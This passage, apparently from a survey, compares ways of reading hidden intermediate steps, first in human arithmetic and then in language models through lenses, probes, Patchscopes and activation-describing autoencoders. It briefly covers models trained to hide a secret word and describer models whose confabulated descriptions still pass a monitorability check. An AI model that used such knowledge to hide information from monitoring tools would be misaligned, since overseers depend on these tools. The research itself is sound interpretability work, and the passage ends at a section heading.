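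Metcalfe and Campbell (2010), in *Switch costs and the operand-recognition paradigm*, offered a different explanation. People are slower to begin a new task after a hard one, and adding two-digit numbers is harder than comparing them, so the extra time might come from switching tasks and have nothing to do with memory for the numbers. To test this, they repeated the experiment with 24 students, but on some trials they replaced the recognition question with one about whether a number was odd or even, which students could answer without remembering the original problem.

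After adding two-digit numbers, the students were slower on this task too, by 162 ms compared with 390 ms for recognition. If switching slows people equally in both tasks, it accounts for about 40% of the effect. The rest is harder to dismiss, especially because the delay was much larger for the second number (631 ms) than for the first (140 ms). The memory explanation predicts this difference, because people who solve 28 + 13 as 28 + 10 + 3 split up only the second number. Thevenot, Castel and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying strategies in arithmetic with the operand recognition paradigm*, later put another task between the sum and the recognition question to even out the effect of switching. In three experiments, people still recognised the numbers more slowly after adding.

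A more serious weakness is that the test may miss real differences in how often people calculate. Adults report calculating more often in simple addition than in simple multiplication, and brain imaging and studies of patients with brain damage also suggest this. The numbers should therefore be harder to recognise after addition. Metcalfe found no difference between the operations in two further experiments, and concluded that the test could not replace people's own reports. Evening out the effects of switching does not answer this objection, because it only removes false differences.

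The two methods have also disagreed in the other direction. *Mental subtraction in high- and lower skilled arithmetic problem solvers* (Thevenot, Castel and colleagues, 2010) used both on subtraction. On problems of medium size, such as a one-digit number taken from 14, skilled and less skilled people reported calculating about equally often. Their recognition times suggested that only the less skilled group calculated more on these problems than on small ones. Thevenot and colleagues took this as evidence that recognition is more sensitive than reports. But the same disagreement would appear if the reports were right and recognition was picking up some other difference between the groups. Metcalfe's case against the recognition test is stronger because it uses evidence from the brain as well as reports.

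### Whether adults count without noticing

The longest-running dispute is about the easiest sums, such as 3 + 2. Barrouillet and Thevenot think adults may solve these by very fast, automatic counting. Adults almost always say they remember the answers, but the participants in Barrouillet and Thevenot's study did not report how they solved the sums, so some might have been counting slowly and knowingly.

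In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) tried to close that gap. Ninety adults solved all 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9, six times each. A week later they solved them once more and reported their methods. The analysis focused on 51 people who said they had remembered the answer to every sum of two different numbers from 1 to 4, and nearly all the other sums up to 10. Their response times on those smallest sums rose by 47 ms for each unit added to the total, but did not rise on slightly larger ones, such as 2 + 6 or 3 + 5.

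This pattern is odd if people remember all these answers, because there is no obvious reason for recall to slow from 1 + 2 to 3 + 4 and then stop slowing. Uittenhove and colleagues explained it by a limit on attention, which can hold about four items at once. In their model, a person who sees 3 + 2 moves three steps along the number sequence and then two more, arriving at 5. At 47 ms a step, she would cover about 21 numbers a second, too fast to notice, so she would sincerely report that she had remembered the answer. Numbers above 4 exceed the attention limit, so she would solve sums containing them another way, probably from memory.

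Another result appears to support them. In an experiment that Michel Fayol and Thevenot published in 2012, adults solved additions faster if the plus sign appeared 150 ms before the numbers. The sign alone can't bring a particular fact to mind, because the adults haven't seen the numbers yet, but it could prepare a general procedure. Showing the sign early did not help with multiplication, which people solve mostly from memory.

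Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, defended the traditional view that adults remember these answers. One of their objections is that if people step through both numbers, 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long, because both need five steps. The 51 people were 48 ms faster on 1 + 4. Counting on from the larger number would explain this, since 1 + 4 needs one count and 2 + 3 needs two. But then 2 + 1, 3 + 1 and 4 + 1 should all take the same time, and across all 90 adults the averages were 740, 756 and 819 ms, so neither simple form of counting fits all the times.

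Chen and Campbell also questioned the link between the reports and the times. The times came from the first session and the reports from the second, after everyone had solved each sum six times. Someone who knowingly counted in the first session could have learned the answer by the second and reported remembering it. Her slow early trials would then be classed as memory trials, and a fairly small number of these would be enough to make the times rise. The 51 people were indeed surprisingly slow, averaging 821 ms on the smallest sums, compared with 716 ms for the adults in Barrouillet and Thevenot's study, where nobody had tried to remove slow counters.

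The two sides also disagree about whether anything changes at 4. For sums without a 1, Chen and Campbell found that times rise in a straight line up to a total of 8, with no break at the supposed limit. Only totals of 9 and 10 depart from the line, and sums to 10 are unusually easy to remember. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, replied that this pattern holds only if the problems that don't fit are left out. If totals of 9 benefit from being close to 10, they argued, totals of 11 should too, but people are much slower on those. They raised a similar objection to the interference model, which predicts the times on the smallest sums well but also predicts a rise on slightly larger sums, where Uittenhove and colleagues found none.

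Another test is whether practising 4 + 3 makes people faster at 3 + 2. It should if they solve both with the same general procedure, but not if they remember each answer as a separate fact. Chen and Campbell describe several experiments in which practice on small sums did not carry over to others. The test can detect a procedure, because practice did carry over between problems such as 4 + 0 and 7 + 0, which people solve by a rule, and between problems such as B + 5 = G, which they solve by counting through the alphabet.

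Thevenot and colleagues had an answer to part of this. Practice did not carry over between sums with 1 either. They considered it known that people solve those sums by a rule, so they took the result as a reason to doubt the practice test. Their argument depends on the claim that adults use a rule for adding 1, which defenders of the memory account need not accept. Thevenot and Barrouillet did not discuss the practice experiments in their 2020 reply.

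The latest study, *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children* (2025), found that response times rose with the size of sums of two different numbers in both age groups. It did not find the break between very small and slightly larger sums that the counting theory predicts, and concluded that its results fit memory better. This is evidence against counting, though perhaps not decisive, since 12-year-olds may still be making their counting automatic. Memory seems the more likely explanation for most adults, mainly because of the practice experiments, but it does not yet explain the flat times on the slightly larger sums well.

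The reports and times could disagree for any of three reasons. The reports may be wrong, because people count too fast to notice. The measure may be flawed, because it combined one week's reports with another week's times. Or the theory linking reports to times may be wrong, because recalling a fact can also take longer as the numbers get bigger, in which case people who said "I remembered" were right. A mismatch alone does not show which explanation is correct, so researchers first need to try each test on problems where they already know the method, as Campbell's group did with zeros and letters.

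## How intermediate steps are read from a model, and how the reading can mislead

Decoders need the same kind of test on known cases. The right test depends on the type of decoder, because each type converts the residual stream into words or values differently and has its own way of wrongly showing a step the model did not use.

### Lenses that borrow the model's last operation

Before a model applies its unembedding matrix, W_U, to the final vector, it rescales the vector (researchers write this as "norm"). It then turns the token scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same thing to the vector h_l from an earlier layer l:

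logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

The result is a ranking of the tokens that the model would favour if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried this on a small 34-layer Gemma model from Google. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the middle layers, the lens showed possible next words such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

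The logit lens works best in late layers, where the vector already resembles the final layer's. An earlier layer may represent "spider" along a different direction from the one that makes the model say "spider", so the lens shows nonsense. Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a two-hop question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated step was "Mars". Both words appeared in the late layers, but below 58% of the model's depth the lens showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

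*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this change of direction by training a translator for each layer. The tuned lens replaces h_l with A_l h_l + c_l, where A_l is a matrix and c_l is a fixed vector, and then applies the unembedding. Training adjusts A_l and c_l to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible, so the tuned lens predicts that output better than the logit lens does.

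The tuned lens can hide intermediate steps because its translator is trained to match the model's output. On the Mars question, the lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. If activations that contain "Mars" and "colour" usually lead to "red", the translator matches the output best by mapping those activations to "red". The decoder then performs the last reasoning step itself, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the model went straight to the answer.

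Gurnee and colleagues found that the matrix A_l did almost nothing in roughly the first third of the model. The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from c_l, which is the same for every prompt, so that part of its readout did not depend on the activation.

However, an answer that a lens shows early can be one the model already has. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a Gemma model answering a question about a landmark in Australia with step-by-step written reasoning. At the question mark, the logit lens ranked the answer, "Canberra", first from layer 27 of 34, long before the model wrote "Australia". The landmark was outside Canberra, so the lens could not have been showing just the landmark's own city. The logit lens isn't trained to predict answers, so this is better evidence than a tuned lens could give that the model already had the answer. It doesn't show whether the model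 worked out "Australia" internally first.

### Probes that learn the task

The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

estimate = w · h + c

where w is the list of weights and c is a constant. To look for the sum in (*a* + *b*) × 2 + 7, a researcher records activations on many such problems and adjusts w and c until the estimate is close to *a* + *b*.

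The danger is that this training teaches the probe to solve the problem. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a way to detect this with what they called control tasks. They were studying probes for grammar, so their control task gave every word a random label, which it kept in every sentence. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word goes with which label. They defined selectivity as

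selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For arithmetic, a researcher could assign each pair of operands a fixed random number, such as 63 for 4 and 17. The same pairs would have to appear in both training and testing, with different multipliers, because a probe could only guess the random number for a pair it hadn't seen. Suppose a probe gets the true sum right 97% of the time. If it also gets 90% of the random numbers right, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 7 points, and it may have memorised the sums too. If it gets 20% of the random numbers right, its selectivity is 77 points.

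Selectivity can't rule out a probe that adds the operands itself, however. Suppose the activation stores *a* along one direction, u, and *b* along another, v, at right angles to it, with both directions of length 1. Then h = *a*u + *b*v, and a probe with weights w = u + v gives

w · h = *a* + *b*.

This probe is always right about the sum and fails on the random numbers, so it has excellent selectivity.

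A second probe can help show whether the first is adding the numbers itself or reading a sum the model has computed. In (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, no sensible method needs 4 + 7. If a probe of the same kind can learn to output 11 as accurately as the first one outputs 21, the probes are probably doing the addition themselves. If it can't, the model seems to have combined 4 and 17 in a way it has not combined 4 and 7.

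Another control is to train the same probe on an untrained model, one with the same layers but random weights. Random layers can carry traces of 4 and 17 to later positions, but they have never learned to add, so a probe that reads 21 from them must be doing the addition itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for a related failure, in which a complete analysis of a system with no relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. The term comes from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish.

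The opposite result, where the probe succeeds only on the trained model, is harder to interpret. The model may have computed the sum, but training may also have led it to represent numbers more regularly, with their sizes laid out along directions like u and v. That would make it easier for the probe to add them itself.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no labels and no training on the model's answers. It asks how a small change to an activation would change what the model says, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. The one for layer l and position t, written ∂h_final,t′/∂h_l,t, lists how much each number in the final vector at position t′ changes when each number in the earlier vector changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

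J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_l,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The average includes later positions because a model may store a concept at one word and mention it several words later, but it excludes earlier positions because information in these models only moves forward through the text. Averaging gives one matrix per layer, J_l, which approximates the combined effect of all the layers above that one. If J_l were the identity matrix, the formula would be the logit lens.

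Averaging the Jacobian over many texts keeps the lens from reflecting the reasoning in a single prompt. On a question about a spider's legs, strengthening "spider" makes the model more likely to say "eight", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would link the spider direction to both "spider" and "eight". In most other texts about spiders, strengthening "spider" still makes the model more likely to mention spiders but has no particular effect on "eight". After averaging, mainly the link to "spider" remains. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, though 10 were enough to beat the other two lenses. In the tutorial's Gemma example, the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first from layers 22 to 24, before the logit lens showed any spider-related word.

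The Jacobian lens and the tuned lens both replace the remaining layers with a linear map, but only the tuned lens shows results that the later layers have yet to compute. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers this explanation in his part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The tuned lens is fitted to data, so it picks up what the later layers usually compute. The Jacobian lens measures the effect of a tiny change to the activation, which is too small to trigger that further computation, so the effect reflects what is already there.

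A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose the later layers look up "Paris" whenever the signal for "France" is above 0.5, and the signal is almost always close to 0 or 1. A line fitted to these data predicts no Paris when the France signal is 0 and full Paris when it is 1, so a lens that uses this line shows Paris. But a tiny change to a signal near 0 or 1 doesn't cross 0.5, so it doesn't affect Paris. The average slope is therefore about zero, and the lens that uses it shows France.

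This advantage depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if activations followed a bell curve, the average Jacobian would be exactly the best-fitting linear map for predicting the model's later final-layer vectors. In the France example, a bell-shaped signal would often lie near 0.5, where a small change does set off the lookup. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the activations picked out by the Jacobian lens are very "spiky", with many values near zero and a few large ones. This spikiness is probably part of why the lens shows intermediate steps, but it is a property of these models that the formula does not guarantee.

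Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens recovered the steps best on all six, though it was only slightly better than the logit lens on two-hop questions and much better on arithmetic with several operations. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on two sets where it was applied at a full stop or a line break, as one would expect of a decoder that shows the next token.

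Not everyone has reproduced these results. Nanda and two junior researchers built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. It worked on misspelled words and on questions in other languages, but not on arithmetic. Nanda thinks the cause may be their own error or the weaker model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2, a much older model. But that test measured how well each lens recovered the next token, and Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at this. A lens that shows intermediate steps should be poor at showing the next token whenever the step and the token differ.

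In roughly the first third of a model, the Jacobian lens shows mostly noise. Either those layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the lens can't read it. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives evidence that the noise comes at least partly from the lens. The R-lens changes how effects are traced backwards through the model so that fewer errors build up, without changing the model's own computation. When a model was asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. So if a step is missing from an early readout, that is weak evidence that the model had not computed it.

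An early "Japan" may not be a step in the reasoning either. Nanda describes models looking up many facts about a name as soon as they reach it. At "Michael Jordan", a model retrieves both basketball and Chicago before it has processed the question. A model that has just read "sushi" may likewise retrieve "Japan" whatever comes next. Researchers could measure how often this happens by taking the same reading at "sushi" in sentences that don't ask about countries.

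### Shared directions and missing words

A lens can also show an intermediate step because the model has the answer. Nanda suggests that "France" and "Paris" may share a general direction for Frenchness, to which the model adds "country" or "capital city". Call these directions f, n and k, and suppose that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Then France is f + n, Paris is f + k, and Germany is g + n, where g is the direction for Germanness. If the activation contains only Paris, the words get these scores:

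Paris: (f + k) · (f + k) = 2  
France: (f + n) · (f + k) = 1  
Germany: (g + n) · (f + k) = 0

The lens can show an intermediate step that the model never worked out. On the question "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model could combine Frenchness with "capital city" in one step, without first identifying the country. The lens would still show both France and Paris, with France ranked above every other country. Nanda thinks this is unlikely to explain the main results in Claude, based on experiments that swap the intermediate step and the answer separately. He thinks it may explain some of his own results in Qwen.

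Numbers could share directions too. If 21 and 42 both activate a general direction for multiples of 21, either number might make the other appear in the readout. A researcher can check this by giving the model problems that reach 42 without going through 21, such as (5 + 9) × 3, and seeing whether 21 still appears.

Another problem is that these lenses can only name concepts that have their own token in the vocabulary. Claude's lens shows "prompt injection", a way of hijacking a model with hidden instructions, as the separate words "prompt" and "injection". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a lens that shows only "photo", which might refer to a photograph or to photoperiodism, the way plants respond to the length of the day.

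This matters for arithmetic because many models split numbers into digits. Such a model has no token for 21, even if it has a single direction for twenty-one. The lens might show "2", which is also the multiplier in the example problem, or "twenty", or nothing useful. Even a clear "21" does not show what the number belongs to. Gurnee and colleagues make the same point about a readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight", which doesn't show how the model relates them.

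One remedy is to give the decoder a longer list of names. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* describes a template lens for Qwen with 13,174 words and phrases, including "New Zealand" and "ice cream". The lens stores a direction for each entry and ranks the entries by how similar their directions are to the activation. But a decoder with a fixed list always ranks something first, even if the right concept is missing. *Template lens* tested a version with only 175 words on 1,400 new passages, and the correct word came first 31% of the time, against 0.6% by chance. On multi-step prompts, this version found the unstated concept at the words that hinted at it but not at the last few positions before the answer, so a researcher who checked only those last positions would have missed it.

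### How easily a search finds a number

The chance of finding a step by luck depends on how widely a researcher looks. A search over 25 layers and 10 positions covers 250 ranked lists. Suppose a researcher counts a hit if 21 is in the top 10 of any list. If each list were an independent random draw from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of a hit in one list would be 10/100,000, or 0.0001. The chance of at least one hit in 250 lists would be

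1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5%. But on a prompt full of sums, the lists may contain little except numbers. If they came from only 100 number tokens, the chance of a hit in one list would be 10/100, or 0.1, and the chance over the whole search would be

1 − (1 − 0.1)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.999999999996.

A hit is then almost certain even if the lens shows numbers at random. Stricter rules help, but less than one might expect:

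| What counts as a hit | 100,000 possible tokens | 100 possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 in any of 250 lists | 2.5% | almost 100% |
| Top 10 at any of 25 layers, one position | 0.25% | 93% |
| First place in any of 250 lists | 0.25% | 92% |
| First place in one list chosen beforehand | 0.001% | 1% |

These figures assume that the lists are independent, but real ones are not. Each layer adds to the same vector, so neighbouring layers tend to give similar lists. If all 25 layers at a position gave the same list, there would be only 10 separate draws, and the chance of a top-10 hit from 100 number tokens would fall from almost 100% to 65%. However, a 21 that made the list by chance would then appear at all 25 layers and look like a strong, steady signal.

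Some numbers are also more likely to appear than others. When Claude counted the characters in a 40-character line, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Values near the operands or the answer may therefore appear far more often than one time in a hundred.

Measuring the rate of false hits is safer than calculating it. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude silently work out a sum while copying a sentence, and searched every layer and position for the result in first place. When they didn't tell Claude to calculate, the result almost never appeared, so their hits on this task are unlikely to be luck. This test is probably less informative for a prompt like "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which is itself full of numbers.

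For such a prompt, a researcher can rearrange the operands. The problem (4 + 7) × 2 + 17 contains the same numbers and signs as the original, but its steps are 11 and 22 and its answer is 39. If 21 still appears as often, the presence of 4 and 17 is enough to produce it. The researcher can also search the original problem for a comparable value that it does not require, such as 24 (17 + 7). Suppose the required sum appears 90% of the time across many problems. If the unneeded sum appears 85% of the time, the 90% is weak evidence that the model computes the required step. If the unneeded sum appears only 5% of the time, chance is not a plausible explanation, though the required sum could still be a by-product.

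Gurnee and colleagues used a fairly generous rule to compare the three lenses. They fixed the token position beforehand but counted a step as recovered if it reached the top ranks at any layer. This is reasonable for deciding which lens is better, since the rule was the same for all three, but the recovery rates themselves are harder to interpret without a recovery rate for unneeded values to compare them with. The R-lens researchers checked each layer separately and averaged the results, so a high rank at a single layer by chance counts for much less.

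### Models that describe activations in sentences

Some decoders produce sentences instead of lists. A researcher can insert an activation into a prompt that asks a model to explain it, or train a model to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder goes further and trains two models together. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one for Qwen3-8B, in which both models start from Qwen3-8B itself. The describer receives a single activation h from layer 24 and writes a text about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces a vector ĥ, its estimate of the original. After some initial supervised training, the describer learns by trial and error, with a reward that is higher the closer the two vectors are:

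reward = −(mean squared difference between h and ĥ)

This method needs no labels, and its descriptions can express relationships that a list of single words can't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the main objection, which is that a description can contain enough to pick out the right activation and still be wrong about what is in it.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with 40 activations and their descriptions. The descriptions identified the right activation 95.0% of the time, against 2.5% by chance. After the researchers changed one claim in each description to a fluent falsehood, the descriptions still identified the right activation 94.9% of the time. The false claim increased the error in the reconstructed vector's direction by 0.06 degrees, compared with almost 24 degrees when the whole description was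 replaced with that of a different activation.

The reward therefore gives the describer almost no reason to get such a detail right. The describer is also a language model that has learned to write plausible, specific text, so it fills in details, which researchers call confabulation. If the same holds for arithmetic, "the model is working out a sum and has reached 23" would earn nearly the same reward as a description with the correct 21. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that confabulation grows as describers train on this kind of reward. They instead trained describers to distinguish whole distributions of possible activations, which kept the descriptions as informative and slowed the growth of confabulation, but did not eliminate it.

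Even a true description of an activation may give a researcher no new information. If the model writing the description can recover the prompt from the activation, it can write the description by reasoning about the prompt, as any language model could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises this problem in its title, where "privileged" information means information a reader could not get from the prompt alone.

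One test in the Qwen3-8B study used English essays by writers with nine native languages. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B for facts such as the writer's native language, giving it either the text or descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, so the descriptions revealed information that the model did not report when it read the text. But the essays contained clues to the writer's language, and the describer may have done some of the inference.

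*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stricter test. The test used models that had each learned to hide one secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). All three versions of a model received the same prompt, so the prompt could not reveal which word a version was hiding. Within that shared text, the descriptions named the right word between 12% and 25% of the time, depending on the underlying model, and one of the other two words less than 3% of the time. This is good evidence that descriptions can convey information that is in the activations but not in the prompt, even though most of them missed the word.

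Arithmetic doesn't allow the same test, because a describer that recovers the prompt can work out the 21 from it. The descriptions would be more convincing on problems the model gets wrong. If the model answers 51 and the description gives the sum as 22, the describer did not get that number by solving the problem correctly.

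## Whether decoded steps appear in the order the calculation requires

If a model gets 49 by doubling 21 and adding 7, it must have the 21 before it can double it. Checking whether decoded steps appear in the required order is therefore one way to test whether the model used them. Researchers studying arithmetic in people could test order by measuring response times, but a standard language model has no comparable response time, because one forward pass runs every layer once, however hard the problem is.

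In a model with 80 layers, the vector at the equals sign passes through all 80 for both "2 + 2 =" and "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7 =". The second prompt takes slightly more computation because it has more tokens, but a hard prompt takes no more than an easy one of the same length. The architecture would therefore make the slope in the min model zero, whether the language model counted, remembered the answer or did something else. The time a user waits for the next token mostly depends on the hardware, the length of the text and how busy the servers are.

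### Substitutes for response time

The easiest substitute to measure is the first layer at which a decoder can read a value. Comparing these layers gives an order within a single pass, but the order depends on the decoder as well as the model. On the two-hop question about Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" without first showing the other two.

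Researchers can change a value at one layer at a time and record which changes alter the answer. A change made too early may fail because the model does not yet hold the value in that form, and one made too late fails because the model has already used the value. The value matters at the layers in between, whether or not a lens can read it there. However, this test requires a vector that represents the value, and an imprecise vector may change other things too.

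Some models can use more computation on harder problems. A model with recurrent depth may be able to loop through its layers more times, and a model that writes out its reasoning can write more tokens. Coconut and CODI, which reason in hidden vectors, can use more vectors. Researchers can then measure how many loops or tokens a model needs to get a problem right. This count is the closest substitute for a response time, but like a response time, it gives only a total for all the steps and does not show what they were. A model may also write tokens it does not need, for instance because it has learned a fixed format.

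### 21, 42 and 49 in Claude Opus 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to follow the values 21, 42 and 49 at the last token of "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". None of them appeared in roughly the first third of the model's layers. All three then rose in the rankings together until they separated at around 71% of the model's depth, where 21 reached first place. 42 reached first place about 8 percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

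This is the order the calculation requires, but the gap between 21 and 42 is less precise than it looks. The paper reports 25 evenly spaced layers, about 4 percentage points apart, so only two readings separate 71% from 79%. The joint rise of 21 and 49 also needs explaining, because 49 should rise later if the model has no trace of it until the doubling is finished. The lens may just have been responding to numbers in general, which are more likely than other words in a prompt full of digits. Or the model may represent an approximate total before it has exact values for the steps.

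An appendix to the paper checks the order without using the lens. To change the first step from 21 to another value, *v*, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations over many prompts in which that step was *v*, and again over many prompts in which it was 21. They added the difference to the residual stream at a single layer:

new vector = old vector + (average for *v* − average for 21)

If *v* is 30, for example, the answer should become 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. The researchers made this change at each layer and compared the model's score for the new answer with its score for 49. The model switched to the new answer only when they made the change around 71% of the way through the layers. Changing 42 worked at around 79%, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers.

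Adding the vector in the last few layers had no effect, even though changing the answer works there. This is evidence that the vector did not contain the new answer itself, which was possible because prompts whose first step is 30 tend to have different answers from prompts whose first step is 21. The vector could still contain information about the operands, since numbers that add up to 30 are larger on average than numbers that add up to 21.

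The order also held on two-hop questions. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the unstated step took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. For arithmetic, though, the evidence comes from one type of problem in Anthropic's own models, and Nanda's group could not get the lens to show arithmetic steps in Qwen.

### Second hops that start too late

In an earlier study, *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found a similar order in smaller models completing two-hop prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, the linking entity, and from him to Yoko Ono. They removed questions the model could answer from a fragment, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because a shortcut would explain those answers.

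The researchers decode vectors with Patchscopes, which takes a vector from one prompt and puts it into another. The second prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder, "x". The researchers replace the vector at "x" with the one they want to read and let the model continue the text. If the model then describes John Lennon, they count Lennon as present in the vector.

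The table gives the average layer at which Patchscopes first found each entity, for questions the models answered correctly. LLaMA, from Meta, and Pythia are both families of open models.

| Model | Link, at the end of "Imagine" | Link, at the last word | Answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
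| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

On average, in all six models, the link appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at the last word. This is the relevant comparison if the model identifies Lennon at "Imagine" and attention then passes that information to later words. At the last word alone, however, the answer came before the link in three of the models. These averages cover different sets of questions because Patchscopes often found only one of the two entities, but they show that the apparent order can depend on which word positions a researcher compares.

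Biran and colleagues also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each half separately. In LLaMA 3 8B, the link first appeared at layer 11.9 on these questions, compared with layer 8.9 on the ones it got right. The link also appeared later on the incorrectly answered questions in three of the other models, but slightly earlier in the remaining two. They suggested that the link sometimes appears so late that the remaining layers no longer contain the fact needed for the second hop.

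To test this, they took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the pass continue. This "back-patching" lets the model process the vector through some of its layers a second time. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

Biran and colleagues used a lenient criterion for those percentages, counting a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some corrections may be luck. Still, the result suggests that these models often have the facts they need but lack the depth to combine them. It doesn't show that every correct answer comes from two hops in sequence, and Biran and colleagues think other routes probably exist.

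### Answers that become readable before the link

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, looked for such routes on longer chains. They used Patchscopes on two fairly small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3-8B, with two-, three- and four-hop questions from the MQuAKE dataset. They kept the questions for which a model got the whole chain and every separate hop right. They compared the first layer where the final answer was readable at the last token with the first layer where the first link was readable at the subject (the name the question starts from).

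Information at the subject can reach the last token only at a higher layer. So if the answer appears at the last token at layer 4, and the link does not exist at the subject until layer 6, that link cannot have produced that early answer. Liu and colleagues call this pattern layer-order inversion. In Llama 3, the averages were:

| Hops | First link, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token | Questions with the answer first |
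|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 | 37.2% |
| 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 | 69.8% |

The average order reversed only at four hops, and by less than 1.5 layers out of 32. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of Patchscopes outputs most similar to the questions, the gap shrank to 0.17 layers. In GPT-J, the answer did not, on average, come before the first link at any length. The percentages in the last column are stronger evidence, but they include only questions on which Patchscopes found both entities (116 of the 275 four-hop questions).

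Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by a mixture of routes. Take the question "The capital of the country where the author of *Emma* was born is". A model could go from *Emma* to Jane Austen, then to England, then to London. But the wording alone calls for a capital city, and an English title makes London a good guess, so the early layers at the last token could recall London before the model has identified Austen. In their account, later attention layers then select the answer from everything the model has recalled. Leaving out other routes, the probability of the right answer is roughly

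P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(answer by steps) + P(direct) × P(answer directly)

where P(stepwise) and P(direct) are the weights of the two routes. P(answer by steps) is the product of the probabilities of getting each hop right. If each hop succeeds 90% of the time, two hops succeed 81% of the time and four hops only 66%. The direct route would therefore matter more on longer chains, which is where Liu and colleagues found more inversions.

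The researchers tested whether the early signal at the last token affects the answer. They added noise to the subject, took the resulting activation at one layer and position, and put it into a normal run. In GPT-J, disturbing early activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject did. In Llama 3, disturbing those early activations had much less effect than disturbing the subject. So the early signal mattered most in GPT-J, while the clearest inversions were in Llama 3. An answer that is readable early in Llama 3 may therefore be largely a by-product.

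The measure may also make answers seem to appear earlier than they do. Patchscopes outputs from early layers are often close to random and, as Liu and colleagues note, can name common places by chance. Searching many layers, with three outputs at each, makes a chance match more likely. Because the measure uses the earliest match, one chance match in an early layer is enough to distort the result. If four-hop questions more often have common names as answers, chance alone could produce more inversions for them. Liu and colleagues' filters reduce this problem, but a better check would be to measure how early a wrong but equally common name appears.

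Patchscopes uses a language model to decode vectors, and that model can also do some of the reasoning itself. If a vector contains "Lennon" and "spouse", the decoding model may supply "Yoko Ono". The answer would then seem to appear before the original model had worked it out.

The two papers also differ on why back-patching works. Biran and colleagues think it gives the second hop the layers it needs, while Liu and colleagues think it strengthens the early recall of the answer. Both explanations predict that back-patching will correct some wrong answers, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. A better test would be to change only the link and see whether the answer changes to match.

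### Parallel routes to one sum

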